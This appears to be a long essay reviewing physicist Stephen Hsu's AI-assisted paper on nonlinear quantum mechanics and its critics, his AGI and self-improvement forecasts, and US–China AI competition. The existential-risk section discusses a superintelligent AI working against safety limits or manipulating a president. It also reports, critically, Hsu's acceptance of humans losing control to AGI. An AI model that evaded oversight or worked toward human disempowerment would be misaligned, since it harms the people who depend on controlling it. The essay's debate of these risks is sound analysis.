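*Physics Letters B* accepted the paper after peer review. Hsu announced it in late 2025 as probably the first theoretical physics article whose main idea came from an AI, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman spread the news. *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) states in its acknowledgements that Hsu used the three models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". He disclosed GPT-5's larger role only after the journal had accepted the paper. His critics later praised his transparency. He was open with readers, but the referees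 probably didn't know where the main idea came from.

### What the paper tried to detect

Quantum mechanics is linear, so the sum of two solutions to its basic equation is also a solution. This is why a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states. It also means that the rule for how a system changes doesn't depend on the system's state. In the 1980s the Nobel laureate Steven Weinberg asked whether this was exactly true, and tried adding small terms to the equation that do depend on the state. Hsu wanted to know whether any such theory could be compatible with relativity.

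According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. There is no single correct way to slice spacetime into successive moments, so a theory must give the same predictions for every slicing. Physicists call this requirement foliation independence.

The Tomonaga–Schwinger equation describes how the quantum state changes when a physicist pushes the current slice slightly forward at one place. Take two places, x and y, too far apart for light to travel between them in time. Pushing at x and then at y leads to the same final slice as pushing at y and then at x, so both routes should lead to the same state. For a nonlinear theory, this gives the condition

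[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(ΔN(x|y) − ΔN(y|x)) = 0

when applied to any allowed state. H is the ordinary rule for change at a place and N is the nonlinear addition. The square brackets stand for the difference between applying the two rules in one order and in the other, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. ΔN(x|y) is the change in the rule at x caused by a push at y. Linear theories have no such term, because their rules don't depend on the state.

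Hsu tried the condition on three theories. In a simple version of Weinberg's, the addition at each place depends on an average at that same place. This version passes if operations at distant places give the same result in either order (microcausality). A version that uses averages from elsewhere fails. So does a model that David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran proposed in 2021, in which the addition depends only on the past, which should prevent anything from travelling faster than light. Hsu then argued that nonlinear change destroys microcausality, which undermines the simple version of Weinberg's theory too.

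### The objections

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, at first thought the paper was merely unnecessary. In his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he pointed out that Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown 35 years earlier what was wrong with nonlinear quantum mechanics. By 7 December he had found a worse problem and updated the post.

Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the condition tests for the wrong property, locality instead of linearity. A theory is local if its rule at each place involves only that place, so even a linear theory fails if its rule at one place involves another. Weinberg's nonlinear theory passes because it is local, although Gisin and Polchinski had shown that it conflicts with relativity.

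Oppenheim uses Alice and Bob to explain the real conflict. They are far apart, and each has one of a pair of entangled particles. The spins always turn out to be opposite, but neither particle has a definite spin until someone measures. Suppose the rule for Bob's particle has a term proportional to its average spin. Up and down are equally likely, so the average is zero and so is the term. Then Alice measures her particle and finds it up. Bob's is now down, so its average spin is −1 and the term is no longer zero. Alice has instantly changed the rule for a particle that may be light-years away. The condition doesn't detect this because it only covers small pushes to the slice, not a measurement on half of an entangled pair.

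Nirmalya Kajuri, a physicist in India, was kinder in *AI's First Physics Paper*. He accepted Oppenheim's point but thought a test for hidden nonlocality could still be useful, particularly against the Kaplan–Rajendran model. He noted that Hsu had given GPT-5 a big hint by mentioning the entire field, but said he would be impressed if one of his graduate students had come up with the idea.

He also raised a more basic difficulty, a result by Torre and Varadarajan that he dates to 1994. They showed that in more than two dimensions, the change in even the simplest quantum field between two arbitrary slices generally doesn't correspond to a unitary transformation (the kind that keeps probabilities adding up to one) within the usual mathematical space of states. The equation Hsu started from may therefore not be well defined.

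Hsu replied in the comments that the difficulty arises only when many small pushes add up to a large change. Each small push is still well defined, and his condition concerns small pushes. Kajuri had already allowed that some version of the approach might survive. Hsu's reply is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Oppenheim's objection.

The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi went further than either of them. In *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026), he argues that the paper's central claim is wrong because, when the nonlinearity is local, the equation gives the same result for every slicing and microcausality survives. For any given starting state, a physicist can calculate how the averages will change and put those values into the equation, which leaves an ordinary unitary evolution that preserves microcausality. Diósi agrees that nonlinear theories allow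 faster-than-light signals, but only when someone measures particles that are already entangled. Hsu had relied on his 2014 result that nonlinear evolution creates entanglement at a distance, but Diósi objects that the theory in that paper was already nonlocal.

### Hsu's defence

Hsu answered Oppenheim briefly in a comment on the *Science Slop* post. He pointed out that the Kaplan–Rajendran model fails his condition even though its inventors believe it escapes the Gisin–Polchinski argument, and suggested that the condition might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. But that model is also nonlocal in the relevant sense, so Oppenheim would expect it to fail. *Manifold*'s show notes link to a recorded discussion among physicists including Oppenheim and Kajuri. Diósi thanks Hsu for helpful correspondence, but Hsu doesn't seem to have published a reply to him.

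In July 2026 Hsu said he still thought the paper was "all correct", and that many people had disliked it because AI was involved. Some probably did, but that doesn't explain these three critics well. Oppenheim used Claude Opus 4.5 to polish his rebuttal, Kajuri called AI a promising graduate student, and Diósi thanked an AI assistant in his next paper on the subject.

That paper, *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026), appeared in September. Diósi wrote it because he disagreed with Hsu about microcausality, and it extends his argument to all theories in which the nonlinearity depends on averages, with worked examples such as a single spinning particle. In November, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) proposed a nonlinear theory in which gravity responds to averages of quantum matter. Its equations respect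 relativity as long as nobody makes a measurement. It considers three rules for measurements, two of which would allow faster-than-light signals. That leaves the third, under which a measurement changes the state only at places and times that light from it could reach. This fits Diósi's view that the trouble comes from measurement. The critics seem to have won the argument, at least on local theories, but Hsu's condition may still be useful for finding nonlocal ones.

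### Why the checking failed

Oppenheim also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review Hsu's paper. Oppenheim reports that none found the flaw until he pointed them towards it, after which GPT-5.1 readily agreed with him. These models are a year old, and current ones may do better. But companies train their models on many of the same books and papers, so a checker from another company may easily miss the same errors as the generator.

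Hsu's instructions to the checker can't have helped. He asked it to look for errors in the equations and the reasoning, but no critic has faulted the condition's algebra. Someone also had to check whether the condition measured what he wanted it to. SuperFocus's checker has an easier job because it can compare a reply about roaming charges with the phone company's own page.

Mathematicians can check some AI work with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and Oppenheim suspects this is partly why they took up AI sooner than physicists. But Lean could have confirmed only that the condition follows from its assumptions.

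Hsu compares an LLM to a "brilliant but unreliable genius colleague" and warns against trusting it outside one's own field. Because it was trained on work from many fields, it may suggest applying a technique from one area of physics to a problem in another. A physicist who knows only the second area may find this thrilling and waste many hours on it, as Hsu did with axiomatic field theory. His advice is good but may not be cautious enough. He had been publishing on nonlinear quantum mechanics for more than a decade and cited both Gisin and Polchinski in the paper, yet neither he nor the referees caught the problem.

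## The arrival of AGI and the competition between the United States and China

Hsu now expects AGI much sooner than he used to. In 2015 he doubted that machines would match people by 2050. In mid-2023 he told three SuperFocus engineers on *Manifold* that within about five years there would be assistants that ordinary people would consider AGI. By July 2026 he thought AI models might be significantly improving their successors within a year or two.

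In 2023 he described a fairly modest assistant. Engineers would give the best available LLM a reliable memory and a module for simple planning, so that it could work out what its user wanted. True AGI, in his sense, would be one giant network that learned to do all of this by itself. He thought this needed another idea at least as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's LLMs, and could easily take 10 or 20 years.

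The assistants arrived about two years early. They remember their users, look things up and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. His estimate of 10 to 20 years now looks too long, but his definition makes this hard to judge, because most assistants are still LLMs with separate software around them. Hsu has not settled the question himself. In his April 2026 interview with Richard Ngo, he said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to regard the scaling of transformers as an interim phase before systems that learn from far less data, as people do. Hsu added that nobody knows when such systems will come. Yet in his notes to the Hoogland interview, he describes the Bay Area as "in the last days before AGI".

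### How a model might improve itself

Hsu made his case for recursive self-improvement in July 2026. He started with post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from general text. He believes, though he isn't sure, that post-training explains most of the recent progress in mathematics and physics. Laboratories pay professors and postdocs to solve problems and write down their reasoning, then train models on the results. He called this a brute-force method, but researchers at the laboratories had told him it was still working.

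Hsu had changed his mind. On 30 January 2025, he said that laboratories might no longer need such expensive examples, because DeepSeek had taught its R1 model to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts. Eighteen months later, he cited the examples as the main reason for progress. Laboratories can use both methods, but he was too quick to dismiss the human experts.

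He then argued that code doesn't limit progress much. AI already writes perhaps 90% of the code at the leading laboratories, but he had heard that the program that trains a huge model may be only a few hundred lines long, because it relies on existing libraries. He thinks the main limits are data and architecture (how a network's parts connect). Models might generate more data themselves by using mathematical software to check their answers. He also thinks the best possible architecture could be ten or a hundred times more efficient than current ones.

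He thinks searching for a better architecture is a lot like physics. A researcher has to understand how information flows through a complicated system, propose a change and design an experiment to test it. So a model that becomes good at physics should also become good at AI research. It could try a new design on a small model of about eight billion parameters and, if that worked, use the design in its own successor, which would be better at finding the next improvement.

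The argument is weakest on experiments. Each one takes computing power and time, however capable the model that proposes it, and a design that helps a small model may fail in a large one, as happened with Hsu's own example.

### Hyper-connections

Hsu's example is a technique from DeepSeek, which used it in its V4 model. An LLM processes text in layers. In the standard design, each layer adds its result to a running record that carries forward to the next layer, so later layers can still use information from earlier ones. In 2024 researchers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, proposed hyper-connections, which replace the single record with several parallel ones and let the model learn how to mix them.

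At each layer, the model multiplies the records by a small matrix (a grid of numbers) to mix them. If each matrix strengthens the signal by 10%, the signal is about 300 times stronger after 60 layers, and training breaks down. DeepSeek's paper, *mHC: Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2025), reports amplification of up to about 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters.

DeepSeek solved this by allowing no negative numbers in the matrix and making every row and every column add up to one. Each new record is then a weighted average of the old ones, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. This remains true after any number of layers. In practice DeepSeek enforced the rule only approximately, and the greatest amplification fell to about 1.6.

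Hsu got the history and the purpose right but the rule wrong. He said that the *squares* of the numbers in each row and column must add up to one, which would not have fixed the problem. A matrix whose four entries are all 0.707 meets this requirement. But if every layer applies that matrix to two records that both start at 1, both become 1.414 after one layer and about a billion after 60.

It is an easy slip to make when talking alone for 50 minutes, and it doesn't damage his argument that DeepSeek's researchers had mostly combined known ideas, which a model might also do. The paper supports this, since it uses a procedure from 1967 to make the rows and columns add up. But someone still had to notice that the procedure would fix a new problem, and then pay to test it in a large model.

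### Teams of agents

Hsu also thinks many AI agents working together may be able to do things no single model can. He calls this an agentic phase transition, after sudden changes such as water freezing. He quoted the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "more is different", meaning that a huge number of atoms can behave in ways nobody would guess from studying one. He gave the Manhattan Project as a human example, since no physicist or engineer could have built the bomb alone.

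Software companies already use teams in which a strong model supervises cheaper ones. Hsu cited a talk by the AI researcher Noam Brown, who pointed out that standard tests reveal little about such teams because testing many agents on a long task is slow.

Ordinary checking of a model's work, as in Hsu's physics research, can produce something that looks like a phase transition. A model that makes mistakes in 10% of steps gets a 50-step calculation entirely right only 0.5% of the time, so the task would look hopeless to anyone who had tried only that model. If one checker cuts the error rate to 2%, the success rate rises to 36%, and if a second cuts the error rate to 0.4%, the success rate rises to 82%. This is very useful, but it is only better error correction. Hsu makes the stronger claim that whole classes of abilities appear only in large teams, and he expected to know much more about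 that by the summer of 2027.

### The autumn of 2026

In July, Hsu thought AI models were still behind the best mathematicians because they had not produced anything completely new. He said a celebrated result on the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which a model had found on its own, combined known ideas from two distant fields.

His judgement was out of date within three months. Anthropic announced in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that one of its Claude models had found a much faster way to solve a central problem in logic, with no human input to the core algorithm. OpenAI's AI independently got the same result, which refuted an assumption behind much of computer science. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. Maier (November 2026)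 explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* that many researchers had expected 2. That month, mathematicians also used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Someone may yet trace these proofs to older techniques, but that would not make the July view correct. Hsu agrees with the mathematician Terence Tao that people, too, mostly recombine known ideas, and the best human mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for decades without solving them.

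Hsu's argument also requires that skill at mathematics carry over to AI research, which is less clear. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the important findings. A mathematician can give a model a precise statement to prove, but a researcher looking for a better architecture has to decide which of many possible experiments is worth the money.

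Still, AI is doing much more of this research than it was. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. But even if the true figure for August is half as large, Claude's share grew a lot in six months.

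Hsu said the sign of self-improvement would be benchmark scores rising faster and faster. The best score on Epoch's index of AI capabilities had been rising by about 14 points a year. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points, which put it above the trend, according to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026). Five points is only about four months of progress at the old rate, so this is weak evidence of acceleration.

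Some forecasters now expect at least as much as Hsu does. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI development. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

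Hsu's own forecast runs until the summer of 2028 and looks more likely now than it did in July. Nobody knows yet whether models will be able to do the whole job with little human help, or whether better architectures will bring the huge efficiency gains he expects.

### Existential risk

Hsu doesn't think anyone can solve the alignment problem of making an AI reliably want what people want. He says he told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute so when he first met its researchers, more than ten years before the 2023 episode. He argues that nobody can predict what a much more intelligent being will do, and points out that he can't make his own teenagers do what he wants. He also argues that in a chaotic system, a tiny disturbance can change everything that follows.

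The argument from chaos proves less than he suggests. Air moves chaotically around a room, but a thermostat still keeps the temperature close to 20 degrees. Engineers don't need to predict everything a system will do to keep it within safe limits. Unlike air, a superintelligent AI might work against those limits, so his point about intelligence is stronger.

Hsu isn't fatalistic about the near future. In 2023 he agreed with one of his engineers that a decent effort at alignment would make it quite unlikely that AI kills everyone. He doubted that an AI could manipulate a president into doing whatever it wanted, and found an engineered virus more plausible. He didn't like putting probabilities on any of this because he thought the world was too complicated.

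In the long run, Hsu expects people to lose control of the planet and hopes it happens "in a nice way". He told The Latecomer that AGIs would in some sense be our descendants, and asked how long anyone really wants ape-like creatures to last. He also thinks we probably live in a simulation, and wondered why he should care what happens to the other apes in it. This is his least convincing remark on the subject, because people in a simulation would still have children and still not want to die. He seems to care more than the remark suggests, since one purpose of *Machine God* is to make powerful people take these risks seriously.

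### DeepSeek and its competitors

Hsu thinks Chinese laboratories became efficient because they had to. They have fewer chips than American ones, partly because of American export controls, and less money from investors. In January 2025 he estimated that DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best widely available model for a thirtieth of the cost. He said the core training of one DeepSeek model had cost less than $6 million, a figure that leaves out salaries and earlier experiments. But he didn't think scarcity fully explained the efficiency. He also considered the work "extremely g-loaded", meaning that it depended heavily on general intelligence, and thought most people couldn't have done it however badly they needed to.

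DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, meaning anyone may download and run them. American companies can therefore use them on American servers without sending data to China. SuperFocus was testing whether they could replace OpenAI's models, and Hsu thought many other companies might switch within six months.

In April 2025, Hsu explained that DeepSeek began as a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a fund that trades with mathematical models. Many Americans assumed that the Chinese government was behind it, but Hsu said it was not one of the five or six companies that the government had named as its AI champions. He also rejected the theory that Beijing had produced DeepSeek by capping pay in finance and so pushing clever people into science, because he thought its founder, Liang Wenfeng, would probably have done the same without the cap. But China's premier had invited Liang to a meeting that January,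 and Hsu expected the company to have no trouble getting resources after that.

The state still matters in Hsu's account, mainly through local government. The notes to Azhar's interview with him compare China's mayors to "mini CEOs". In the April 2025 conversation, Hsu said a party office keeps records of each official's achievements, though he acknowledged that plenty of corruption remains. In *Venture Capital and Technology in China with Bohan Lou* (2026), he said Beijing sets some priorities but almost every market is "insanely competitive". Lou, a venture investor from Shanghai, had visited a drone fair in Shenzhen where every niche seemed to have 200 companies selling the same thing. He doubted that many of them made money at home, and said the survivors go abroad and destroy the local competition.

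### Cheap tokens and expensive shares

In July 2026 Hsu applied the same idea to AI companies' shares. He used figures from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose among many models. Use of American models there had been roughly flat for a few months, and most of the growth had gone to Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM 5.2.

He warned that token counts can be misleading, because American tokens might cost five or ten times as much as Chinese ones. If each country supplied half the tokens and American ones cost eight times as much, customers would spend $8 on American models for every $1 on Chinese ones, and American firms would take 8/9, or 89%, of the revenue.

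But investors pay for growth. If the number of Chinese tokens then doubles while the American number stays the same, total use rises by 50% but total revenue by only 11%, and American firms get none of the increase. Hsu concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI might be overpriced if each sold shares at a valuation of around $1 trillion. He said a fair value for OpenAI might be $300 billion, which would still be an amazing success. Hsu has no obvious grudge against OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, was an early investor in one of his startups.

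The logic is sound, but OpenRouter is a poor sample. Its customers signed up for a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they probably care more about price than a bank that buys directly from Anthropic does.

Hsu has been too gloomy about AI shares before. In 2023 he thought smaller, compressed models might reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, and suggested it might be a good time to take profits. Nvidia was then worth about $1 trillion, and two years later more than $4 trillion. In January 2025 he called the plans for giant American data centres a "grift", partly because DeepSeek had made AI so cheap to run. Both times he underestimated how much more AI people would use as it got cheaper. His 2026 argument is better because he allows for enormous demand and asks who will get the money.

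Investors have not agreed with him so far. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 19 November, and the price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, November 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The shares fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45% above that price (Fortune, December 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*). That price values Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, twice the figure that Hsu thought might be too high.

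A few weeks of trading can't show what a company is worth in the long run. Fortune's headline about OpenAI is closer to what Hsu feared, though OpenAI may be losing as much business to Anthropic as to China. The main test will be whether American firms can keep charging several times as much as their Chinese competitors for slightly better models.

### Chips and export controls

China's ability to keep up depends partly on chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Hsu has long doubted that this would work. In a 2023 episode on Huawei, Hsu and TP Huang, an AI engineer who follows Chinese technology, discussed the idea that sanctions had solved a coordination problem for Chinese chip companies. Chinese phone makers had little reason to buy from inferior local suppliers until the sanctions left them no choice, which gave those suppliers the customers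 they needed to improve.

In January 2025 Hsu said that there was "kind of no gap" between the best Chinese and American models. If Chinese laboratories got millions of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in the next year or two, he thought, any remaining disadvantage would "definitely" not be decisive. He also mentioned a strong model that the Chinese company iFlytek had trained entirely on Huawei chips. By April he put the gap at perhaps six months or less. He later debated the question with Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, in The Spectator's *Have America's chips controls backfired?*

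Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council until 2024, makes the best case on the other side. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he argues that Huawei is probably stuck with 7-nanometre manufacturing, an older process that fits fewer transistors on a chip. Nvidia can improve its chips by moving to newer processes, but Huawei has to find other ways, such as packaging two older processors together to make its 910C. McGuire thinks Huawei's plans up to 2028 show how little progress it expects.

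McGuire seems to be right about the hardware. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work. But DeepSeek told TechNode, in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026), that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 already handles substantial traffic for one of its models. However, answering users' questions is easier on weaker chips than training a leading model.

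Hsu's forecasts about the models themselves have held up better. Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public American models (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). In cybersecurity, the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). So "no gap" was an exaggeration, but "six months or less" was about right, and the shortage of chips has not been decisive so far.

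If Hsu is right about self-improvement, a gap of three months could grow quickly and become decisive. A model that redesigns itself has to test its new designs, and a laboratory with more chips can run more tests. Hsu said in July that the process would need enough money, power and chips. A fast-growing gap would undermine his forecast about China.
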